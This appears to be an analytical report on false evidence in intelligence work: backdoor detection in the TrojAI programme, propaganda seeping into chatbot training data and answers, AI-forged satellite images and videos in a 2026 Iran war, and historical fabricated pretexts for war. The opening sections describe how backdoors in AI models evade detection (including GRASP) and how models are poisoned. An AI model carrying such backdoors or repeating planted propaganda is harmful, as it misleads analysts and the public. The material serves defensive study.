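Weight analysis did little better than guessing in the February 2023 round on object detection, the task closest to finding trucks in satellite images. None of its seven variants scored above 0.56. That round mixed several datasets, model designs and types of trigger, so the models' weights probably differed for too many reasons besides the backdoors. Weight analysis also has to learn from a collection of similar models, both clean and backdoored, which an agency with a one-off military model may not have. It is less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are faint. It also gives only a probability that a model is backdoored,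 without a trigger that anyone can examine.

Trigger inversion held up better but can take a lot of computing. In the August 2022 round, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, against a limit of ten minutes, until a group led by Purdue University found a way to narrow the search. The method generally assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. It can fail if a model has several triggers for the same error, or if the trigger looks like something that belongs in the picture. One of the programme's own groups also developed GRASP, a way of planting backdoors that gets past this kind of search.

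Two groups scored a perfect 1.00 on language models in 2024, but the test set contained only 12 models and the triggers were easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which appeared so often during the poisoning that the model always completed "mercury" with the other two words. The Purdue group's detector also averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 language models, though the group had prepared 113 of them itself. This detector searches for a fixed sentence that the backdoor makes the model produce, so it would probably struggle to detect a backdoor that only slants a summary. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem.

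All these scores come from collections in which about half the models had a backdoor, and in practice the proportion is presumably much lower. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have one, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the clean ones. It then raises 108 alarms, 99 of them false.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some of the false alarms in TrojAI pointed to real weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a rival who discovers such a shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans, and they are hard to tell from deliberate ones. The Purdue group found that patches could fool ordinary object detectors more than half the time, while the triggers it recovered from backdoored detectors often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A patch that works 60 percent of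 the time could therefore come from either kind of model.

The same group tried to tell planted triggers from natural ones by checking whether a suspicious pattern merely contains features that normally distinguish one category from another. If it does, the trigger is probably natural. This check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent, but false alarms persisted throughout the programme. Finding a trigger can justify taking a model out of service, but it's poor evidence that a rival sabotaged the model.

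An agency may prefer to repair an expensive model. The TrojAI groups tried to repair models by retraining them, removing parts of them or filtering their inputs. In a 2024 test on image classifiers, simply pruning weights left the triggers working 24 percent of the time and reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51 percent. The best method in that comparison corrected the signals inside the model as it processed each picture. With this method, the triggers worked 7 percent of the time, and accuracy on normal pictures stayed at 96 percent or higher.

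But this method had learned from known backdoored models and from pictures containing their triggers, which a defender rarely has. It also uses reference pictures, and in a separate experiment the triggers' success rate rose from 18 to 29 percent when those pictures came from a different source. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

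### The Pravda network

A state can also try to influence language models without a trigger, by publishing so much propaganda that models absorb it in training or find it when they search the web. Developers can block a website from search results fairly easily, but it's much harder to remove text that a model has already learned from.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites, which only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reports in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that the network has targeted more than eighty countries and regions, mostly through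 machine translation.

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network's articles were probably entering training data and that the sites seemed to target chatbots rather than human readers. The sites publish directories that make their pages easy for automated programs to copy, but this is weak evidence of intent because many ordinary websites do the same to attract search engines.

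NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian disinformation network in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports this figure and says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. But Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* points out that NewsGuard didn't release its test questions and had designed two-thirds of them to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard also counted an answer as disinformation if it only urged caution about an unverified claim.

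Other tests have given different results. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a study from Harvard's Kennedy School in which testers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to four chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a larger test that the American broadcaster and NewsGuard ran on six chatbots with web access.

| Test | Questions | Result |
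|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Study cited by UTS | 13 on Kremlin-linked narratives | 5% repeated disinformation, 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | About 25% failed to debunk the claim properly |

The percentages measure different things. Half of NPR's questions assumed that the false claim was true, and NPR counted muddled, partly right answers as failures. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official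 confirmation. By NPR's measure, the chatbots still failed less often than a first page of ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above those results failed more often.

### Questions with few good sources

A chatbot that repeats a Russian claim may have found nothing else on the subject. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the research group ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) uses the term "data voids" for subjects on which searches turn up few legitimate sources. On these subjects, propaganda has few other sources to outweigh. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, some false stories reach chatbots by accident after spreading widely among people, while others are deliberate attempts to corrupt the models.

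The Harvard study concluded that uneven information online was probably a bigger problem than deliberate manipulation. NPR cites similar work by Morgan Wack, a researcher in Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others found that models can do much better on these questions when their training data includes fact-checking articles. So a lack of reliable sources explains much of the error but doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can look for these gaps and fill them.

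Evidence that propaganda has entered the training data is harder to get. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before they use it.

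DFRLab tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned by giving it the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the archive had copied it at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model didn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

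A model that can recite the RT article might still reject its claims when someone asks about them. Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment, which DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm, doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles would change a model's ordinary answers, because its models behaved normally unless the trigger appeared. DFRLab also says that only complete retraining can repair a poisoned model, but in that experiment further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

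Technical accidents affect what gets into the training data. Some pro-Chinese sites load their articles with a script that the archive's software doesn't run, so the archive saved only empty pages. Press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state television documentary. A propagandist could get the articles archived too by changing how the pages load.

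### What models say about Iran

The best 2026 evidence on Iran is *The engine behind the answer*, an audit by Gazzetta and the Persian fact-checking site Factnameh. It replaced two reports from earlier in the year that were meant to compare how each model searched the web. The researchers withdrew both after learning that their testing service had sent some of the models to the same outside search engine without telling them.

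On August 14, 2026, they put 48 questions to seven models, 36 in Persian and 12 in English, on subjects such as the 2022 protests and the nuclear programme. They asked each question twice and tested five of the models with their own search as well as with a shared search engine, which gave 1,152 answers. Of these, 88 (7.6 percent) aligned with the Iranian government's account. In 63 of the 88 cases, the question was phrased in the government's terms, for example by asking how Iran's enemies had exploited an event.

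When the seven models used the same search engine, their average scores were almost the same, so much of the apparent difference between them came from the search. With that engine, between 31 and 33 percent of the sources they cited were outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda. Sources linked to Iran made up less than 16 percent, so the Iranian state doesn't dominate these answers. But a reader may mistake a collection of government-funded sources for independent confirmation.

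Users also can't tell whether a model has searched at all. Google's Gemini used its own search for only 21 percent of the Persian questions, compared with 54 percent of the English ones, and otherwise answered from what it had learned in training. The scores are somewhat uncertain because an AI model graded the answers without a human check, and between 4 and 21 percent of the questions got a different score the second time.

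Iranian propaganda may also be less of a factor than people assume. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* found that most of the false claims it tracked during the war favoured Iran, but that only a handful began in Iranian state media. NewsGuard suggests that the bombing of Iran's leadership and state broadcaster may be one reason. (It sells such data to AI companies as protection against propaganda, which gives it an interest in the threat, though this finding plays the threat down.)

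Chatbots can spread a false claim even when no propagandist planted it. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Grok and Perplexity helped spread a false story that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran. According to Euronews (2025), the story began when people misread public flight-tracking data. An analyst who asked a chatbot to confirm it could have received the same error and taken it for a second source.

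### No known case in an intelligence system

Nobody has publicly shown that a rival poisoned a model used by an intelligence agency or by treaty inspectors. The backdoored models in TrojAI were test models, and the audits of propaganda examined commercial products. Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article from 2026, argues that the Pentagon is neglecting this threat but says it is unclear whether the Pentagon's systems have encountered it. The article also overstates the evidence by saying that a model reproduced material from the Pravda network, when the Russian article in DFRLab's test came from RT.

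The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, since a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears and an agency that found one would have good reason not to disclose it. But results from chatbots don't apply directly to an agency's model, because the agency can limit it to vetted reports and classified data that the Pravda network can't reach. The risk is greater when analysts use a general model to summarise public material about a place such as a remote missile base. Few outsiders write about such places, so the host country may have published most of the available material.

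An article from the think tank CEPA describes a hypothetical case in which officials watch an AI system confirm that an enemy has broken a ceasefire, based on material that might be fake. The article rightly warns against treating repetition as confirmation. Before trusting such a finding, an analyst would have to trace each report to its origin. If a hundred sites copied a story from the same Russian broadcaster, they count as one source.

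## Fabricated satellite images in the 2026 Iran war

Analysts often use satellite images to check online reports about a military base, because few outsiders can visit the base but commercial satellites photograph it regularly. Forgers have exploited trust in these images for years, and they became much more active after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026.

German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2026) explains that AI tools make it trivial to add fire or rubble to a real Google Earth picture. Most people also have little idea what a satellite image of a fire should look like. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 AI-made images and videos about the war during its first two weeks. That count covers every kind of scene, such as missiles hitting Tel Aviv,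 and omits any fakes that nobody caught.

### The Tehran Times image

The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, posted two satellite images on X. It said they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike destroyed it. Other users identified the site as Al Udeid, the large US air base outside Doha, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

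The buildings in the pictures are actually in Bahrain, at the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama. DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture dated February 10, 2025, in which every vehicle stands in the same position. The "after" image is an AI-altered version of the same picture. The news agency AFP noted that a row of parked cars was in the same place in both images, although they were supposedly taken more than a year apart, before and after a drone strike. Some buildings had also changed shape, and the debris formed repeating patterns. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* credits AFP and Factnameh with exposing the fake.

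DW counted over 950,000 views of the newspaper's post, and AFP put the total in the millions as the image spread in several languages. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so these figures don't measure how many people believed it.

Iran really had attacked the base in Manama. The New York Times published genuine images from two satellite companies, Planet Labs and Airbus, that showed damage there. The newspaper that ran the fake picture had named the wrong country, but a reader who learned that the picture was fake could easily conclude, also wrongly, that Iran had not hit the base.

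### How fact-checkers exposed other fakes

In early April, a picture of a burning US base in Kuwait spread on Facebook, Instagram and Threads shortly after an Iranian attack injured 15 Americans at the Ali Al Salem air base. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared it with satellite views of that base and three others and found no matching group of buildings. The picture also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images they create or edit.

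Another image supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran while the real planes were elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP found a SynthID watermark in it. The story was believable because Russia has painted bombers on its runways. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* addresses the false claim that Iran had confirmed the trick.

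An impostor also posed on X as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images and doesn't use X. One picture the impostor posted showed smoke rising from Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. All the explosions were at nearly the same stage, which suggests the forger copied one plume several times onto a real picture of the oil tanks.

The table adds a case from Niger, where images spread of the main terminal at Niamey airport on fire during a militant attack.

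| Fake | Clue | What the checker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed radar "in Qatar" | Parked cars hadn't moved since 2025 | An old picture of the base |
| Burning base in Kuwait | Layout matched no known base, SynthID | Old pictures of several bases, Google's watermark reader |
| Bombed aircraft outline in Iran | Gibberish coordinates, SynthID | The image itself, Google's watermark reader |
| Burning refinery in Qatar | Copied smoke plumes | The image itself |
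| Burning airport terminal in Niger | The satellite company Vantor's own images contradicted it | A recent picture |

In the first four cases, the forger made a mistake that anyone could find without a new satellite image. A careful forger would use the right base, move the cars and add plausible damage. To refute such an image, a checker would need a genuine picture taken after the supposed attack, and those were hard to get for much of 2026.

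### Planet Labs withholds its images

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than two hundred satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, more often than any other commercial operator. Customers normally receive its high-resolution images within hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes the stages in which the company stopped supplying images of the war. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that some of them became available again in July.

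| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| March 11 | The delay grows to 14 days and covers all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| April 4 | Planet withholds images taken since about March 9 indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | Planet begins to restore access |

Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians. It presented the March delays as its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. In April, it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to voluntarily withhold images of the area. Vantor, its main American competitor, also restricted images but said it was following its own long-standing policy. Such requests are hard to refuse because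 the US government is these companies' largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes.

Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, accepts the reason for a short delay. He told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem, and that the indefinite hold was probably a response to embarrassing discoveries, though he called this a guess. Early in the war, journalists had used satellite images to show more damage to US bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. The US agencies that CJR asked about the restrictions either declined to comment or didn't reply.

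The case for a longer hold is weak here because Iran already had pictures of the damage and published more than a hundred of them. Otherwise, a longer hold might have helped to keep Iran from learning which of its strikes had worked, since a damaged radar stays where it is, while troops and aircraft may move within two weeks. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, although members of Congress and the administration suspected it. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered images of the same places. If so, the restrictions mostly affected journalists and aid organisations.

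Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, told CJR that independent checks are most valuable in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Even Planet's first delay was longer than that, so its images came too late to help expose fakes in that period. It's less clear that the restrictions led to more fakes, because the New York Times count covers the first two weeks of the war, and Planet's images were available as usual for about half of that time.

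Washington Post reporters got around the restrictions, but they had to start with images from one of the countries at war. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how they found 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media, checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and laid the Iranian images over Planet's last available ones. The Iranian images appeared genuine, and the reporters counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites.

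Genuine images can still give a false impression if the publisher leaves some out, and Iran had a strong incentive to show its successes and not its misses. The reporters reduced this problem by searching older Planet images and found ten damaged structures that Iran hadn't shown. The Sentinel images are less detailed than Planet's, so they confirm major damage more easily than small changes.

On July 13, the EU agreed to an American request to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for 24 hours after collection. According to Geoawesome, the delay applies to a specific part of the Sea of Oman, so it is much narrower than Planet's hold. But Bergman used these satellites to expose the false warship tracks, and outside checkers had relied on them more heavily since Planet's images disappeared.

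### Were any governments fooled?

The United States could ask the people at the base whether Iran had destroyed the radar there, or check with its own spy satellites, so it didn't need Planet's images. The Tehran Times image could mainly mislead people who had neither source, including most journalists and voters.

The fact-checkers and researchers who exposed these images did not report that any government had mistaken one for real, but a government might keep such a mistake quiet, as it might with a poisoned model. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists thinks such images are unlikely to start wars or influence targeting on their own. He is more worried about panic and sudden shifts in public opinion. Governments may have to respond to those even when their own intelligence is accurate.

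Some governments, like the public, depend at least partly on others for satellite images. Saudi Arabia has two dedicated observation satellites of its own, both launched in 2018, according to Kelevitch, and otherwise depends on images from others. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that can show details 25 centimetres across, but the full group only entered operation on June 9, 2026, more than three months into the war. A state that relies on another country's images can also lose access when it needs them. In 2025, the US temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the American government had bought.

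### Google's "create image" feature

On July 30, 2026, Google added an experimental feature to Google Earth that let users alter satellite images with an AI model called Nano Banana 2. Users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type what they wanted to see there. Google suggested using the feature to plan a building or show Pompeii before the eruption. Korda used it to add a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

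Google told critics that it blocked harmful topics and that every image carried a SynthID watermark, which anyone could check with its Gemini app. Within hours, researchers had used the feature to make images of bomb craters, nuclear power plants and crowds of refugees. According to FAS, they also quickly disproved the claim about checking the watermark. Korda adds that even a working check would help little, because someone who comes across a shocking picture is unlikely to run it through a watermark reader.

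A critic quoted in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) called the opportunities for abuse "literally boundless". On July 31, a day after the launch, Google said it was temporarily withdrawing the feature while it built stronger safeguards. The withdrawal removed a convenient tool, but the forger behind the Tehran Times image had altered a Google Earth picture months before the feature existed.

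### Imaginary soldiers in Ukrainian villages

Analysts who map the front line in Ukraine often rely on videos of soldiers raising flags. They geolocate these videos by comparing the buildings in them with satellite images to find where they were filmed. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have exploited this by slipping into villages that Russia didn't control and raising a flag for the camera. In June 2026, Russian sources began using AI to add the soldiers and flags instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War's September report *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026).

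Geolocation can't expose these videos because the village is real. The forgers probably record real footage of a place near the front and use a video model to insert soldiers. Some publish a map with the video to help analysts find the location. Analysts have to look for errors in the soldiers and the flag, such as a man of impossible size or a flag that melts into a roof. The forgers make this harder by cutting, zooming and panning so that the soldiers are visible only briefly.

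Between June 1 and August 30, ISW found at least 35 videos that it suspected were altered: 8 in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. ISW suspected the rest mainly because of visible errors. The conclusion that Russia was claiming places it hadn't taken is also supported by the other evidence ISW uses to track the front line. ISW judged that Ukraine still held most of the places in the videos at the end of August.

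One case is particularly convincing because Russian sources helped expose it. On July 27, a Russian military blogger posted a video of a soldier with a flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz, in the Kharkiv region. Both Russian and Ukrainian sources pointed out that the soldier had improbable proportions and suddenly vanished. A Russian source later claimed that the general in charge of the area had dismissed the commanders of the regiment and battalion involved.

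ISW thinks this began with a few bloggers and units rather than as army-wide policy. Some units may have wanted to convince their own superiors that they had met the Kremlin's deadlines. Commanders who believed such a video could then make plans around positions their troops didn't hold.

On July 3 and 4, Russian sources posted at least four suspected or confirmed fake videos of soldiers in Kostyantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region. The videos supported Putin's claim that Russia had captured the city, which he stressed in a July 4 call with President Trump, according to a Kremlin aide. The call was an attempt to influence a foreign government, but it doesn't show that Trump saw the videos or believed the claim. The United States could also check the city with its own satellites.

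The fakes have continued since the report. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a November 15 clip that a Russian blogger presented as an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, also in Donetsk. ISW cited the clip as AI-altered.

### The school in Minab

People can also dismiss real evidence as fake. On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Journalists found that the United States had probably carried out the strike, apparently by mistake. The Pentagon at first disputed this and later said it was still investigating.

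When families buried the children, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts run by Iranian opponents of the government abroad immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani, who works for the human rights group WITNESS, says the people who dismissed images from Minab used no forensic method and argued instead that the lighting was too good or that a scene looked like a performance.

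They had some grounds for suspicion, since AI-made images of the strike were also circulating and Iran's government has a long record of lying about deaths. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can use them as an excuse to reject genuine evidence, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. A person can raise a doubt in seconds, without making a fake or proving that the picture is one, but checking the picture can take days.

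Satellite images provided evidence independent of the Iranian government. Strick told CJR that Planet's images were central to documenting the damage because investigators couldn't reach the site. The strike happened six days before Planet's first delay. After April 4, investigators of a similar strike would have had to ask Planet for an exception. Korda warns that the government responsible for such a strike could also publish a fake, perhaps a satellite image of suspicious tunnels under the school.

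The same thing has happened in Ukraine. After Russia claimed a town near Kupyansk, a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking through it, and Russian sources called the videos AI-generated, according to RFE/RL's *'Not AI'*. The fake Russian flag videos presumably make that accusation more believable, even though Russians made them.

Doubt can also put people in danger. During the 12-day war of June 2025, fake emergency alerts and fake official messages circulated in Iran alongside real warnings of air strikes. Rigot and Alimardani describe how people had to work out whether a warning was real, sometimes in the middle of the night with the internet cut off.

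### Watermarks, detectors and provenance records

A SynthID watermark is good evidence that somebody used one of Google's AI tools on an image. Full Fact points out that it can't show whether the tool invented the whole scene or changed part of a real photograph. In the Kuwaiti case, the fact-checkers needed the mismatched layout to conclude that the whole picture was probably invented. The absence of a watermark shows very little, because a forger may have used another company's model or edited the picture by hand.

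Forensic detectors look for statistical traces of AI in an image, so they can work even if the forger's tool doesn't add a watermark. They give a score rather than a definite answer. One detector, ImageWhisperer, gave a 73 percent confidence score that a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar was AI-generated. DW treated the score as supporting evidence, because such tools are known to flag genuine pictures too. The visible Gemini logo, which the forger had left in the corner, was much stronger evidence.

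In ISW's figures, detection software flagged 10 of 35 recent videos suspected to be fake (29 percent) with high confidence. This gives some idea of how detectors perform, but it is not a proper test or a true hit rate, because nobody knows for certain that all 35 were fake and ISW doesn't report how often the software flagged genuine videos. ISW also reports that the software sometimes missed alterations that a trained person could plainly see, and that suspected fakes were getting past it more often. A clean result is therefore poor evidence that a video is real.

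People also misread visual clues. Gibberish text helped expose the image of the bombed aircraft outline. But when Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza, tried to raise money for food online, users accused him of being AI-generated because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled. The blanket was real, and misspelled English is common on cheap textiles.

Provenance records are meant to authenticate genuine images rather than detect fakes. Under C2PA, the main standard, a camera or program attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. Alimardani says such a record could give authentic pictures a history that others can verify, which might have helped with the photograph from Minab. These records made no difference in the Iran war because most phones don't sign their pictures, most AI models don't add a record and most platforms don't show one to users.

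Wider use of provenance records might help news organisations most. Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its coverage of Iran that were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through a French agency, with each company relying on the one before it. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. An unbroken record could have shown editors that origin, and they would have had reason to question the pictures if the record was missing.

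But if every picture without a record became suspect, people with older phones would find it even harder to prove what had happened to them. A valid record also can't show that a scene was staged, just as authentication can't show that a tank is inflatable. A signed video of the Russian soldiers who slipped into villages in 2025 to raise flags would pass the check.

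## Fabricated pretexts for war and false warnings of attack

The fakes from the Iran war appeared after the fighting had started, so they can't show whether false evidence causes wars. Three older cases are more useful because investigators later learned much of what leaders knew when they chose to use force. In all three, false evidence helped a government justify an attack, but only Hitler clearly ordered the deception.

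### The staged attack at Gleiwitz, 1939

Ten days before Germany invaded Poland, Hitler (1939), in *Second Speech by the Fuehrer on 22 Aug. '39*, promised his commanders a propaganda reason for starting the war. He said the reason didn't have to be plausible, because nobody would later ask the victor if he had told the truth.

In August 1939, the SS was preparing a pretext for invading Poland. Alfred Naujocks, an SS officer, swore in a 1945 affidavit for the Nuremberg trials that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the security police, had ordered him around August 10 to fake a Polish attack on a German radio station. The station was in Gleiwitz, near the border. Naujocks said Heydrich wanted "actual proof" for the foreign press. According to TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident*, Hitler first planned to invade on August 26, with staged attacks on the station, a customs office and a forestry post the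 night before.

After a delay, Naujocks received the code word by telephone at noon on August 31. At eight that evening his men seized the station, and a Polish speaker broadcast a message against Germany. The Gestapo had arrested Franciszek Honiok, a 43-year-old farmer known for his Polish sympathies. They drugged him, shot him and left his body at the station as evidence. German troops invaded the next morning.

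The German government was trying to deceive its own public and foreign countries. It summoned American correspondents to the scene but let no neutral party investigate in detail. Hitler cited the border incidents in his speech to the Reichstag without naming Gleiwitz. Opinion abroad was sceptical, and Britain and France declared war on Germany on September 3.

Much of what historians know about the operation comes from Naujocks, who had an interest in saying that he had followed orders. But Hitler's speech of August 22 is separate evidence that he decided on war first and then wanted a pretext for it. Better verification could have exposed the fake sooner, but it would have been very unlikely to save Poland.

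### The second Gulf of Tonkin attack, 1964

On August 2, 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer that was intercepting signals off the coast while South Vietnamese commandos raided nearby. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack, which never happened. Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* uses intercepted messages to show that North Vietnam's navy spent that night salvaging two boats damaged in the first battle. Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the US government.

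A Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam made the first mistake. It intercepted part of a message telling boats to get ready for "military operations". The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a voyage, but the Marines still sent an urgent warning of an attack on the destroyers. A navy station in the Philippines interpreted the same message as being about refuelling, but gave its report a lower priority, and it came out about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

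The crews were now expecting an attack. Brief radar echoes appeared from all directions, and the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at them. Sonar operators reported over two dozen torpedoes. Officers later realised that the sound came from the destroyers' own propellers, reflected off the rudders during sharp turns. The pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Within an hour after the action ended, the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported "many doubts" and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

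President Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases by 2 p.m. in Washington, without waiting for the search. At 2:33 p.m., the NSA issued a translation that looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, with two boats lost. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara treated it as proof. The NSA had probably merged two separate messages, at least one of them about August 2, and had turned the word "comrades" into "boats".

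The translation came half an hour too late to have caused Johnson's decision, although it may have kept him from cancelling the strikes before the aircraft took off. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes without the intercepts, which include the false warning from Phu Bai. In NSA's reply, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, quotes McNamara, who was defending his own conduct when he testified in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

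Giles accepts that there was no attack but rejects Hanyok's charge that NSA staff deliberately skewed the evidence. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack. The agency's official chronology used six, all of which suggested North Vietnamese aggression. Giles answers that the chronology was for internal use and that the agency had sent its reports to the CIA, the Pentagon and others at the time. On either account, American crews and analysts misled themselves without any deception by North Vietnam, and the administration then told Congress that the attack was certain.

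Johnson had political reasons to believe the attack had happened. He was running for re-election against a hawkish opponent, and in June his officials had drafted a resolution that would let him use force in Southeast Asia. The Senate passed a version of it after the August strikes, with only two votes against. On September 18, two other destroyers reported a very similar attack, fired almost 300 rounds and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search, which found neither debris nor oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

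By September Johnson already had his resolution, so the search wasn't the only difference between the two cases. But a similar search in August would have delayed the strikes by perhaps a day. The sustained bombing of North Vietnam began only after a real attack on an American base in February 1965. The imaginary battle gave Johnson the legal authority for a larger war, though he might well have obtained that authority in some other way.

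### The Niger papers and Curveball, 2003

The Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq largely with claims that Iraq was making biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear case came from forged papers about a sale of 500 tons of uranium by Niger. By early 2002, a foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA what it called the text of the agreement, and that October an Italian journalist gave a set of the documents to the US embassy in Rome.

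State Department analysts doubted the papers that same month. The CIA did not examine them properly for several months. In January 2003, President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February. VOA reported at the time that the agency compared their format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. One document referred to Wednesday, July 7, 2000, which was a Friday. On March 7, the agency's head told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) said that American analysts did not dispute this. The invasion began on March 20.

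The biological weapons case rested mainly on one Iraqi, whom American officials called Curveball. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, CBS News later named him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and described him as a poor student, not the brilliant chemical engineer he claimed to be. He had arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999 and was the source of nearly 100 reports about mobile laboratories that supposedly made biological weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. Two suspicious trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

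Two years before the war, a satellite image had contradicted Curveball by showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts set the image aside, partly because they thought Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. When years of searches by UN inspectors turned up no mobile laboratories, the CIA took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, but under the analysts' reasoning no observation could have proved Curveball wrong.

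Some people at the CIA distrusted Curveball. The agency had no regular access to him, and the military intelligence service that distributed his reports had never tried to check who he was. A CIA division chief later said that in autumn 2002 an officer from the service handling Curveball had warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief's superiors remembered the following months differently. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on February 5, 2003, apparently never heard of these doubts.

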